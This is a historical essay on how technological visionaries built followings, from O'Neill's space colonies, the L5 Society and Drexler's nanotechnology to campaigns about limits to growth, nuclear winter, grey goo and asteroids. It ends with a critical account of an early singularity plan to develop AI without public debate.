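By the summer of 1972, O'Neill had spent more than two years trying to publish his plan for space colonies, but no reviewed journal would print it, according to the National Space Society. He didn't want it in science-fiction magazines, where readers might not take it seriously. A friend, the former astronaut trainee Brian O'Leary, arranged a lecture for him at a Massachusetts college and urged him to "take his ideas to the people". O'Neill began speaking at universities whenever he could.

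In May 1974 O'Neill held a small conference at Princeton with seed money from the Point Foundation, a charity associated with Stewart Brand. Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for the counterculture. O'Neill told the meeting that a first colony for about 10,000 people would cost $31 billion, and that people could be living in space within fifteen to twenty years. By comparison, Apollo cost about $25 billion, according to the historian W. Patrick McCray in *California Dreamin'*. On 13 May the *New York Times* reported on its front page that scientists had hailed the colonies as "feasible now".

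O'Neill had avoided publicity until then, and the response taught him how powerful publicity was. In July he sent interested friends a newsletter, SSI's *Newsletter on Space Colonization* (1974), listing coverage in *Time*, the *New Yorker* and elsewhere, including "a fairly dumb editorial" in *Fortune*. *Physics Today* published his article in September. Keith Henson, an electrical engineer in Arizona, made at least 500 photocopies of it.

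Official interest followed in 1975. NASA had given O'Neill a first grant of $25,000, and in July he testified to a House subcommittee. That summer NASA and Stanford University brought together about thirty scientists, engineers and students at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to study the plan. They found no insurmountable obstacle but estimated the cost at $100 billion, more than three times O'Neill's figure of the year before. Even so, they argued that the colonies might pay for themselves, and O'Neill called a press conference to announce the results.

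Their optimism about money rested on a second proposal, which O'Neill took from the engineer Peter Glaser. Huge satellites in a high orbit, where night and cloud never interrupt the sunlight, would collect solar energy and beam it to Earth. O'Neill argued in *Science* that colonists could build these satellites from lunar material and sell the power. This gave him an answer both to the fuel shortages that had recently made American drivers queue for petrol and to the warning in *The Limits to Growth*, a much-discussed report of 1972, that the planet could not support continued growth.

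Gerard O'Neill explained his proposal for space colonies on Merv Griffin's and Johnny Carson's television talk shows, and then in *The High Frontier*, a popular book that came out at the start of 1977 and appeared in eight languages. Governor Jerry Brown of California had announced "an era of limits" in 1976, but the next year he told an audience of space advocates that colonies were only a matter of "when and how". A Chicago columnist called him "Governor Moonbeam", and the nickname hurt him for years.

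The plan both inspired and annoyed people. Brand printed a long argument about it in his magazine. Some readers saw a commune in orbit, while others, who believed in small and simple technology, were horrified. The writer Lewis Mumford dismissed the colonies as "technological disguises for infantile fantasies". *The Conquest of the Future*, Reason's sympathetic review of McCray's book on the subject, raises a more practical objection. People who moved into an early colony to escape limits would live in a sealed container with far tighter limits than anyone proposed for Earth.

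Publicity also reached people who controlled budgets. After the television programme *60 Minutes* covered O'Neill in 1977, Senator William Proxmire, who was well known for attacking government waste, promised "not one cent for this nutty fantasy". NASA ended its support for this research in September 1979. O'Neill had by then founded the Space Studies Institute to raise private money, and by 1984 nearly a thousand people had pledged it $100 a year for five years, although few of them could expect anything tangible in return.

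### Who joined

Keith Henson and his wife Carolyn ran a small technology firm in Tucson. O'Neill invited them to speak about farming in space at his 1975 conference after another speaker dropped out. That August they founded the L5 Society, using O'Neill's mailing list and another from the conference to find members. Keith gave it the goal of disbanding at a mass meeting in a space colony.

The society had 126 members in November 1975. Its first big recruiting success came the next year at a science-fiction convention in Kansas City, where Keith spoke to about 1,500 people. McCray reports that more than two-thirds of the members were under thirty-five, that most were single men, and that about 70 per cent had degrees. One member described the society as a "post-graduate camp for space nuts". A few teenagers in Pasadena set up a chapter at their high school and persuaded speakers from the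 nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory to visit.

The politics of the L5 Society's early members varied much more than their backgrounds. Some had campaigned against the Vietnam War or for the environment, and others were libertarians. At different times the society's supporters included Timothy Leary, the advocate of LSD, and Barry Goldwater, the conservative senator. A congressman once told an L5 conference that its members were "5 percent Democrat, 5 percent Republican, and 90 percent anarchist", and they cheered. Because nobody had built a colony, supporters could imagine it as any kind of society they wanted. This helped recruitment, but the board quarrelled constantly. The idea also drew people whom Carolyn Henson called "space groupies", some of whom arrived at the Tucson office with all their possessions. O'Neill worried about the publicity and kept his distance, and years later he referred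 to the Hensons as "those people in Arizona".

Estimates of the wider movement's size are uncertain. McCray writes that pro-space groups claimed some 40,000 members in 1980. This matches the first figure from a survey by the science writer Trudy Bell. According to Michaud, she found about 40,500 people in citizens' groups that May but later lowered the number to 33,800. Many people also belonged to more than one group. By July 1982 the citizens' groups had quadrupled in size, but most of that growth came from the Planetary Society, a largely educational body with about 120,000 members.

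The L5 Society was always a small part of this. McCray says it never had more than about 5,000 members. During its best-known campaign, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space* gave a figure of 3,500, and Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* gave 4,000. But Michaud, who interviewed the society's officers, says it grew to about 9,500 by 1984, after sending recruiting letters to science-fiction readers, so McCray's figure probably holds only for the earlier years. In 1984 one of its leaders estimated that only 300 members, about 3 per cent, were giving it twenty or more hours a week.

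### The fight over the Moon Treaty

The society's greatest political victory was over the Moon Treaty, the common name for an agreement on what states may do on the Moon and other bodies in the solar system. A United Nations committee negotiated it during the 1970s. It declared the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and provided for an international regime to share those resources once anyone could exploit them.

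L5's leaders were alarmed when they learned of the draft in 1978. O'Neill's colonies would need lunar material, and the leaders believed private companies would not invest in mines under such a regime. Many members also cared about personal freedom in space. Keith Henson complained that the treaty allowed warrantless searches and compared it to "fish setting the conditions under which amphibians could colonize the land".

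When the committee sent the finished Moon Treaty to the General Assembly in July 1979, the society had almost no lobbying experience or presence in Washington. But Keith had read about Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who was fighting parts of the draft Law of the Sea treaty, which would have put similar rules on mining the ocean floor. Carolyn contacted him in August. Ratiner told her that about $100,000 would be enough to defeat the Moon Treaty, and the campaign ended up costing less. The board voted to fight, even though one member, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, reportedly thought the cause was lost and another, an international lawyer, favoured the treaty.

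*Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House* (Ratiner, 1979) reports Ratiner's testimony to a House subcommittee on 6 September, when he warned against signing on the society's behalf. Members wrote letters and telephoned Congress. Young volunteers, among them Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, visited congressional offices to explain the objections to staff. Ratiner went to the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He recalled having to show them that the opposition was "not just me plus 3,000 kooks", and he gave them a draft letter to the Secretary of State. In November Senators Frank Church and Jacob Javits sent the Secretary a letter urging him not to sign.

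The American delegate still voted for the treaty at the UN, and the General Assembly adopted it on 5 December, but the State Department did not sign it. The following July, one of the department's lawyers conceded at a Senate hearing that there was no chance of signing that year, as L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) reported. The United States had not signed by the time Michaud published his history in 1986.

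The society's magazine, L5 News (1980), claimed that the government had been ready to sign the treaty and push it through the Senate, "but for our efforts over the last three months". Michaud gives the society much less credit, and Thomas Heppenheimer, who had written a popular book on space colonies, said that "L-5 was the tail on a very large dog". Michaud found that Ratiner and the members of Congress who were against the treaty opposed it mainly because of the Law of the Sea, since they wanted to prevent restrictions on seabed mining. The treaty's few supporters had not organised. The aerospace industry's trade association and the manufacturer United Technologies also opposed parts of the treaty, according to L5 News (1982).

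Michaud's account is more convincing than the magazine's, partly because the society had overrated itself before. Its leaders believed they had helped to rescue a mission to Jupiter in 1977, but most of the congressional staff and officials Michaud asked thought the society's influence had been marginal at best. Still, the society noticed the treaty early and paid for the lobbyist. It also let Ratiner say that he represented citizens acting on principle with no financial interest, which his other allies could not do. The mining interests might have turned to the Moon Treaty eventually, but L5 got them to look at it in the autumn of 1979.

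For a few months the society was in much the same position as people living near a planned data centre. Its members could read the text they objected to, knew which officials would decide, and only had to persuade them not to sign.

In January 1980 President Carter's budget left out $5.5 million for further studies of solar power satellites, which O'Neill's supporters saw as the best economic reason for building colonies. The society campaigned for the money with the same lobbyist and many of the same volunteers as before. It also formed a "phone tree", in which 500 to 700 people each called others on a list, who called others in turn, until all had contacted Washington. The society won in two committees but lost in the one that controlled the money. It had allies at Boeing and in NASA, but this time its opponents had organised too. Supporters of small-scale solar power disliked the satellites,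 some environmentalists feared their microwave beams, and the big energy companies did not want the competition.

Michaud concludes that it is easier to organise people against a threat to their dreams than for a goal as distant as living in space. The two campaigns fit that conclusion, but they also differed in that one asked the government to hold off and the other asked it to spend. After the defeat, the society mentioned colonies less and less and campaigned for a space station instead. According to Michaud's chapter *Organizing for Politics*, the movement's first lasting political committee gave only about $4,000 to 28 candidates for the 1984 elections, when political committees of all kinds gave $113 million.

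### Drexler and a different kind of organisation

Eric Drexler had been in the colony movement from the beginning. He was O'Neill's first research assistant while a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he sat on the L5 board. In a 1977 book, he predicted that he probably wouldn't die on Earth. By then he was becoming interested in building things at the smallest possible scale.

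In a 1981 scientific journal article, Drexler argued that if chemists learned to design proteins, they could use them to make devices the size of molecules. Those devices could build better ones, and later generations could assemble materials to an exact atomic plan. Drexler did not say how to build any particular machine. He compared his paper with early theoretical work on computers, which had established what a computer could do without predicting its parts. He later called this kind of work "exploratory engineering", meaning the design of things that nobody can make with current tools.

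Drexler's popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves, and perhaps repair human cells. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote the introduction, and *Time* called the book the "bible of nanotechnologists". Also in 1986, Drexler and Peterson, who had married and moved to Silicon Valley, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto.

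Foresight's founders recruited first from the space movement, because they knew it best. Jim Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped them start, told McCray that they had studied the L5 Society's mistakes and wanted a non-profit organisation to deal with the ideas, but not one "as mass-movement oriented as L5". Foresight held conferences where academic scientists met executives and enthusiasts, and by 1993 it was giving substantial prizes for research on building things with atomic precision.

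This suited Silicon Valley, where some wealthy people already thought as Drexler did. Peterson said that programmers knew the power of controlling things digitally and loved the idea of doing with atoms "what you can do with bits". John Walker of Autodesk, a company that made design software, expected engineers to need a program for designing molecules one day and hoped to sell it to them. Mitch Kapor, a founder of the software company Lotus, also gave money. According to Bennett, a more typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public and gave a few thousand of it. With donors like these, Foresight didn't need tens of thousands of members to pay its bills.

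Drexler avoided building a mass movement, but newspapers and magazines often wrote about him in the late 1980s, and in 1992 Al Gore invited him to speak at a congressional hearing.

### The scientists who left Drexler out

Many scientists disliked Drexler's fame. McCray writes that the publicity made Drexler controversial, and that his lack of conventional laboratory research made matters worse. A Stanford engineering professor said in 1991 that nobody should take Drexler seriously because he was "too far out". Drexler's admirers also hurt his reputation. People who had arranged to have their bodies frozen after death eagerly took up his book because it suggested how doctors might one day revive them, and he spoke at their conferences. Magazines illustrated his ideas with "nanobots", tiny robots that swim through the blood fighting viruses, though he did not use the word. His idea of self-copying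 machines also led to fears of "grey goo", a swarm that consumes everything.

Drexler tried to answer the scientists in their own terms with his second book, *Nanosystems* (1992), which was much more technical. It won a publishers' prize for the year's best computer science book, but its readers were still mostly programmers rather than the chemists he had to convince.

Some of the opposition to Drexler was technical and had little to do with his fame. A scientist could reasonably doubt that his protein machines would work. There was also a more gradual way forward. In 1990 two IBM researchers spelled out their company's name by moving single xenon atoms with an existing instrument. Distillations' *A Future without Limits* explains that the chemist Richard Smalley and others preferred to advance in small steps with tools like this one, and rejected Drexler's more revolutionary approach. Yet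 in the early 1990s Smalley had made use of Drexler's popularity, often referring to his writings to win support for nanotechnology.

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal programme to fund research at the scale of atoms and molecules. The scientists and officials who designed it largely ignored Drexler. The nanotechnology law of 2003 also favoured gradual advances in chemistry and physics, which have produced better sunscreen and tennis balls, among other things. By 2006, according to Reason, one nanotechnology physicist was saying that Drexler's name "can't be spoken in polite society".

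In an interview for *Interstellar Visioneers* (Cooper, 2013), McCray said that anyone who promotes an idea has to accept that others will distort and modify it. He thought O'Neill took this more calmly than Drexler, and added that more was at stake in nanotechnology because it had real funding. Researchers could use the word Drexler had made famous to seek a share of billions of dollars in grants without adopting his programme, whereas nobody was going to get rich or win a professorship by taking over O'Neill's idea of space colonies.

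McCray thinks that without Eric Drexler, thousands of researchers would probably still be doing work similar to today's nanotechnology, but they might call it something else or see it as several separate subjects.

### How a visioneer builds a following

McCray calls people like O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer". A visioneer imagines a whole society changed by a technology, does detailed design work to show that the technology is possible, and promotes it to the public and policymakers. This combination distinguishes visioneers from novelists, who only imagine such a society, and from most engineers, who only do the design work.

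The visioneer starts with calculations, to have an answer for people who call the idea science fiction. A popular book then takes the conclusions to readers who could not check the calculations themselves. The book's readers can form what McCray calls a "textual community", a term he borrows from historians of the Middle Ages, who use it for groups that gather around an authoritative text. Readers of *The High Frontier* or *Engines of Creation* shared a vocabulary before they met, and newsletters and conferences then brought them together as a network. Some members of the network, or their friends, had money, and with their support a visioneer could set up an institution, such as the Space Studies Institute or Foresight, that kept working when reporters lost interest.

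The order of these steps varied. O'Neill had patrons and a conference in 1974 and an independent society of followers in 1975, well before his book came out. Drexler could move faster because he inherited part of O'Neill's network, and Brand supported them both. None of the steps requires the technology to exist, which is why visioneers can attract patrons and followers for a machine that nobody has built. They also need a date near enough to matter. McCray notes that O'Neill and Drexler both described futures they expected to take part in, more than two or three years away but much less than two or three centuries.

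The steps do not raise the enormous sums needed to build the technology itself. Reason's reviewer, a libertarian, reluctantly concedes that visioneers seem to need big government and big business, and that the surest way to get their support, as with the first rockets, is to show a military use. Von Braun could do that. In the 1980s many L5 members tried to do the same, arguing that weapons in orbit would open the way for settlers. Disagreements over this helped split the movement. The Space Review's *The Visioneers* points out that the colonies also depended on frequent, cheap Space Shuttle flights, which never came.

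A network can still be useful after its first plan has failed. Cooper compares such a network to an insurance policy, because somebody else can pick up the idea later. Bennett, who joined L5 before he helped start Foresight, also co-founded a rocket company. Its motor technology eventually went into SpaceShipOne, which in 2004 became the first privately funded craft to carry a person into space. McCray counts Kurzweil as a visioneer too. When Kurzweil and a partner announced Singularity University in 2009, they based it at the Ames Research Center, where O'Neill's summer study had met in 1975.

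## How did warnings about hypothetical catastrophes become campaigns?

O'Neill designed his space colonies partly in reply to the warning in *The Limits to Growth*, which persuaded many readers in 1972 that their societies would collapse unless people accepted strict controls on births and consumption. Distillations describes the colonies as his way of avoiding those controls. Over the next thirty years, three more warnings about disasters that nobody had lived through became famous: nuclear winter, "grey goo" and the impact of a large asteroid. Of the four warnings, only the one about asteroids got its promoters most of what they asked for, although it inspired no mass marches.

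### A computer model with millions of readers

The Club of Rome, a private circle limited to 100 scientists, planners and business leaders, wanted a study of how the world's problems affect one another. As Seefried recounts in *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (2011), the Club rejected a first proposal as too complex and too slow. It then turned to Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT who had built computer models of factories and cities. His student Dennis Meadows led the team that produced the study in eighteen months.

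The model tracks population, food production, industrial production, natural resources and pollution. Each affects the others, often after a delay. If pollution takes years to harm crops, for example, people keep building factories after they already have too many. The team entered figures for 1900 to 1970 and used the computer to project them forward. In the "standard run", where nobody changes how they behave, population and industry grow beyond what the planet can support and then fall suddenly within a hundred years. They still collapsed when the team added recycling and substitutes for scarce materials. The team therefore called for a "deliberate, controlled end to growth" in both population and capital, and suggested that people could put their energy into education, art and music instead.

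The launch of *The Limits to Growth* was planned as a meeting for a few dozen scientists but grew into an event for hundreds of dignitaries and the world's press, according to the Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm*. Donella Meadows had written a summary in plain language, and the Club published it before the team had finished the technical report. This helped sales but also made the book easy to criticize. The Yale economist Henry Wallich called it "nonsense", and several newspapers and magazines later took the same view. Dennis Meadows counted 2.5 million copies sold by the autumn of 1973. Estimates of total sales range from 10 million (Dartmouth Library, *The Limits to Growth*) to 12 million (the Club of Rome).

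Readers who agreed with the book wanted different things. Herbert Gruhl, a conservative member of the West German parliament, wanted a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, to limit births and consumption. The British magazine *The Ecologist* called for small, self-sufficient communes, but also for state control of population. The Social Democrat Erhard Eppler found an argument for "free democratic socialism" in the book. Even the sponsors did not hold to its central demand. Alexander King, a founder of the Club, wrote in 1972 that the immediate problem was not to stop growth but "to change its nature", because people's jobs depended on industry.

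The way the book framed the problem explains much of this. It blamed a way of life that nearly everyone in rich countries shared, and no official had the power to end growth. As a first step, the Club's executive committee proposed a world forum where statesmen and scientists could discuss the problem, but it is hard to rally the public behind a forum. People who accepted the book's graphs could also still disagree about what to do.

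People also argued about how far to trust the computer model. The MIT team said that its graphs were "not exact predictions", but also that a computer could trace the consequences of its assumptions "without error". A research group at the University of Sussex replied that a model is only as good as its assumptions. Christopher Freeman, a member of the group, called *The Limits to Growth* "Malthus with a computer", after the economist who predicted in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply but underestimated technical progress.

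The debate led some people to organise. *The Ecologist* issued an appeal that led to the People Party, a forerunner of Britain's Green Party, and Gruhl helped to found the German Greens. The West German Social Democrats put "quality of life" into the title of their 1972 election manifesto. The British Labour Party, occupied with strikes and unemployment, took much less interest.

It is still too early to say whether the central forecast was right. Resilience (2022) points out that the standard run shows major disruption beginning only in the first half of the twenty-first century, so critics who declared the book refuted in the 1990s were premature. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the world had stayed close to the standard run. This supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the run mostly shows continued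 growth for those years, which the book's critics also expected.

### A demand that fitted on a ballot paper

Early in 1980 the American activist Randall Forsberg wrote a four-page call to halt the nuclear arms race. According to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), she had already presented the idea to a receptive group, arguing that the great majority of Americans would completely agree with it. She asked both superpowers for a "mutual freeze", under which they would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The word "mutual" mattered because Americans overwhelmingly supported a freeze by both sides but not one by the United States alone, as Fiske found in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), a review of more than fifty studies.

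The demand for a nuclear freeze was short enough to put to a vote almost anywhere. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people filled Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. The campaign also collected more than 2.3 million signatures. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze. The Arms Control Association says it was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. According to NukeWatch's *New York City, 1982*, it was on the ballot in only nine states, where some 18 million people voted and 60 per cent of them were in favour.

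Like the other warnings, the nuclear freeze campaign concerned a hypothetical catastrophe, although the warheads already existed and two governments owned them. People in Vermont had never seen a nuclear war, but they could vote for the freeze by raising their hands at a meeting they would have attended anyway.

The two governments never adopted the freeze. In May 1982 Reagan announced that he would negotiate a new arms treaty, which the campaigners thought did not go far enough, and in the autumn of 1983 the Senate rejected a freeze resolution. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) calls the day in Central Park the movement's peak. According to Fiske, about 77 per cent of Americans agreed with a mutual freeze, but most supporters never wrote a letter, joined a group, gave money or signed a petition. She found that the activists' opinions were only a little stronger than other people's.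 The main differences were that activists thought about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could help to prevent it.

### Carl Sagan's winter

Nuclear winter gave people another reason to fear nuclear weapons. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues got the idea partly from Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. Its instruments showed that the dusty air was warmer than usual and the ground much colder, because the dust was blocking sunlight. Sagan's group began to ask what large volcanic eruptions, and later nuclear explosions, might do to the Earth. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks added an important factor, the smoke from burning cities, forests and oil fields.

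*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes the group's main case, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war in which sunlight falls to a few per cent of normal and temperatures drop to −25 °C. Crops and farm animals die, so many people who survive the bombs starve. Sagan told readers that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them.

Carl Sagan told the public about nuclear winter before the research was published. After an informal review in April 1983, he and his colleagues submitted their paper to *Science*, which scheduled it for December. Sagan described the findings on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came free with Sunday newspapers and claimed 80 million readers, and presented them at a Washington conference the next day. A public relations firm, Porter Novelli, promoted the conference, found artists to paint the frozen Earth and arranged a satellite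 link with Soviet scientists.

A box in the *Parade* article, headed "Something you can do", suggested writing to Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, and the magazine offered to deliver the letters. Powell finds a striking mismatch between the worst disaster imaginable and writing a letter in response. The complaint is fair, but the box did name the two men who could order a nuclear war, which is more than *The Limits to Growth* had offered its readers. Sagan had no demand of his own. He wanted both countries to cut their arsenals, and people who agreed with him could already join the freeze movement.

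Network television journalists also largely ignored the theory, even though they accepted it almost without question, according to a 1989 study by David Rubin and Constance Cummings that Powell summarises. The journalists already assumed that nobody would survive a nuclear war, so they saw little news in another way that one could kill people.

Scientists later revised the nuclear winter theory several times. The first calculations used a very simple atmosphere with no oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in which oceans keep the land warmer and rain removes some of the smoke. They found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might damage harvests in Asia, but the smoke stayed too low to do so. From 2007 Alan Robock and his colleagues revived the theory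 with modern climate models, in which smoke that reaches the upper atmosphere stays there for years. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise.

### What *The Day After* did to its viewers

Three weeks after Sagan's article, the television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. An estimated 80 million to 100 million people watched it. Freeze groups had obtained copies in advance, organised viewing parties and given their local speakers a manual on handling interviews. Overpeck shows in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (2012) that conservatives expected the film to cause panic, while activists hoped it would win converts.

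Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, tested this with random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of its broadcast. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. The film did not change people's views on weapons or start a new campaign. The one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan. Other researchers surveyed national, local and classroom samples minutes to months afterwards. Fiske cites fourteen reports, none of which found any effect on the nuclear policies people preferred.

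Fiske found that viewers of the film spent more time thinking about nuclear war and became gloomier about food, medical care and their own chances after an attack. The extra attention faded within several weeks. People who had not watched also reported more thoughts of nuclear war, which suggests that weeks of publicity caused much of the increase. The film's own effect is hard to isolate because researchers could not find a comparison group that had not been exposed to the publicity.

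Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, disagree with part of this picture. They questioned people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, which can reveal small changes that separate samples miss. After the film, people felt less able to influence events, whereas Fiske had reported no change, but they were more likely to say that they intended to act against nuclear war. Such intentions are poor evidence of action, as the Dutch petition against cruise missiles showed, and Fiske reports that most people who contacted antinuclear groups after the film only wanted information. ABC received 1,075 calls immediately after the programme, 662 of them supportive, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'*. If 100 million people watched, that is about one call for every 90,000 viewers.

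Opinion polls from the same months suggest that most of the worry predated the film and Sagan's article. Powell reports that 51 per cent of Americans worried "a lot" about nuclear war in June 1983, and 59 per cent did in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In December, after both the film and the article, the figure was 60 per cent. In another December poll, 18 per cent named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, twice the average for the year. That fits Fiske's account of a brief rise in salience, but nuclear war still ranked second, far behind the economy, which 52 per cent named.

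With 77 per cent already in favour of a mutual freeze, the film had little room to raise support. It also did not discuss what governments should do or how ordinary people could influence them, whereas the freeze campaign gave people something specific to vote for. This is a clearer difference between the two than the fact that the film was a story, because both concerned the same real weapons. Timing also complicates any comparison of their success, since the march took place in 1982, the year when Americans were most inclined to expect a nuclear war.

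Reagan, a viewer who could act on the film directly, wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell believes it prepared Reagan for his later agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev to remove a class of missiles from Europe. Overpeck is more cautious, because Reagan first responded by speeding up research on missile defence, and went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe.

### Grey goo and sunscreen

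Drexler had described the danger of runaway self-copying machines in *Engines of Creation*. If one tiny machine and each of its copies could build another copy every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 68 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials first. A swarm of such machines, known as "grey goo", would take those materials from living things.

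Bill Joy brought this fear to a much larger audience with an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He also worried about genetic engineering and robotics, because each might produce something that could copy itself. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up research that was too dangerous. The essay was widely discussed, partly because Joy was a famous computer engineer, but he had no organisation behind him and gave readers no particular law or laboratory to oppose.

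The ETC Group, a small organisation based in Canada that had campaigned against genetically modified seeds, focused on the extremely small particles that manufacturers were already putting into sunscreens and cosmetics. Nobody knew much about what these particles did inside the body. In January 2003 the group asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had rules for testing them. That spring, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles had read the group's work and feared that self-replicating robots, or "grey goo", would destroy the world. The prince, who was worried about the particles, wrote in 2004 that he had never used the expression and didn't believe in such robots.

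The headlines didn't reach most of the public either. In January 2004, after months of such stories, a survey of about 1,000 people in Britain found that 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology and only 19 per cent could define it at all. In an American survey that Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published the same year, more than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it.

The British survey was part of an inquiry that the government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. But it advised factories and laboratories to treat the particles as hazardous, and recommended that a scientific committee assess them before companies used them in products such as cosmetics. It did not recommend the moratorium,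 and governments never imposed one. Since 2013, however, European law has required cosmetics makers to label ingredients that are nanomaterials, which met part of the sunscreen campaign's demands. Joy's call for relinquishment had no comparable result.

Physics also gave reasons to doubt that tiny robots would work. In Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, a collection of blog posts, the physicist Richard Jones explains that molecules in warm water constantly batter anything so small, and that proteins stick to its surfaces, even diamond ones. Designers could seal a robot's machinery inside a clean casing, but it would still need to take in molecules from outside, and Jones had seen no convincing design for an entrance that keeps the wrong ones out. He was writing about medical robots, but a machine that fed on living things would face the same conditions.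 He admits that none of this proves such machines impossible. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that useful molecular factories would not need machines that copy themselves in the open.

### Counting asteroids

Astronomers who worried about asteroids wanted governments to pay for a telescope survey, which was a much more modest request. An object about a kilometre across would cause a global disaster if it hit the Earth. Such objects follow predictable orbits, so a survey can find them and show whether any is on a collision course.

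Congress first asked NASA to study the asteroid threat in 1991, and NASA credits the leadership of George Brown, a congressman with a physics degree who chaired the House science committee. NASA's report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, proposed a network of telescopes that would cut the time needed for a nearly complete count of large near-Earth asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years. The name "Spaceguard" came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*.

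Jupiter's gravity tore the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 apart in 1992, and in July 1994 astronomers watched the pieces hit the planet. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short official history, says that the collision gave the search "significant impetus". The timing supports this. David Morrison, a scientist involved in the planning, recalls in a letter published by SpaceRef that Congress asked for a ten-year survey during the week of the impact. The following month, NASA appointed a committee led by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to plan the survey.

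The search did not get funding even after people had been able to watch a collision. Morrison says that NASA effectively rejected the committee's recommendations in 1995, and that the matter revived only in early 1998. According to *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018), astronomers learned on 11 March that year that an asteroid nearly a kilometre wide might hit the Earth in 2028. They soon ruled out an impact, but the false alarm had made the news. At a House hearing that spring, the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, scolded NASA for not "walking the talk" on funding. In July, NASA set up an office to coordinate the search, aiming to find at least 90 per cent of the large objects within about ten years (NASA, 1998).

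Two films about asteroids and comets came out that year, *Deep Impact* in May and *Armageddon* in early July. Both came after the false alarm and years after the requests from Congress in 1991 and 1994, so they can't explain those events. But NASA announced its new office two weeks after *Armageddon* opened, so the films may have made the decision easier to take or to publicise. Morrison also mentions several television documentaries from early 1998. Most of the credit belongs to the scientists, who had a plan ready, and to a few legislators who kept asking for it. The comet led them to demand a deadline, and they were able to try again after the false alarm, though NASA had already turned them down.

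The search also cost little. In 2002 NASA was spending about $4 million a year on it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Panel*. Nobody had to have fewer children, disarm or close a factory, and astronomers were glad to do the work. They reached the 90 per cent goal by the end of 2010. Finding an asteroid does not stop it, though, and NASA first changed the path of one in 2022, by crashing a spacecraft into it.

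## Why did early singularity advocates avoid a mass audience, and why did some change their minds?

The astronomers who wanted an asteroid survey didn't need a mass movement, because a few members of Congress and one agency could give them what they asked for. The first people to organise around the singularity didn't want one, because they hoped to build a superintelligence and feared that the public might stop them.

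### A plan to finish before anyone could object

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how to create a machine more intelligent than people by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought the work was too much for any single project, so Singularitarians would start the core software as an open-source project, and he hoped that an AI industry would grow up around it. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could kill everyone, and he thought a superintelligence could prevent that. Most of the plan concerns programming and fundraising, but one part covers "memetics", his word for spreading ideas.

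He wanted publicity to bring in supporters without making enemies, and hoped that nobody would start organising against the project, as nobody yet had. The safest path, he wrote, required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, politicians who did not interfere, and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He had already dropped the idea of running the AI on computers all over the internet, largely because it would have given regulators and protesters an obvious target. If new laws made the work too inconvenient, the programmers could move to Australia or China. In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), a mailing-list message, he had hoped that "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic".

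Yudkowsky doubted that the singularity would remain little known, because he thought someone else would spread such a powerful idea if singularitarians did not. He therefore planned three stages of outreach, with the general public last.

In the short term, Yudkowsky wanted founders, donors, writers and brilliant programmers, whom he planned to look for among readers of science-fiction magazines and of Slashdot, a news website for programmers. Once an institute existed to make the cause look reputable, its members would try to convert all of Silicon Valley, through articles in *Wired* and well-known technologists who might speak for them. They would address the general public only when they had to, or when they had the resources to sustain a public controversy. Yudkowsky recognised that if they waited for a controversy to start, their opponents would have the initiative. But if the project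 could reach the singularity without ever becoming a political issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should."

He did ask whether it was right to leave "the average guy" out, but called the question somewhat moot because everyone would find out eventually. That answer is weak because, in the plan's best outcome, people would find out too late to object.

### One recruit for every thousand readers

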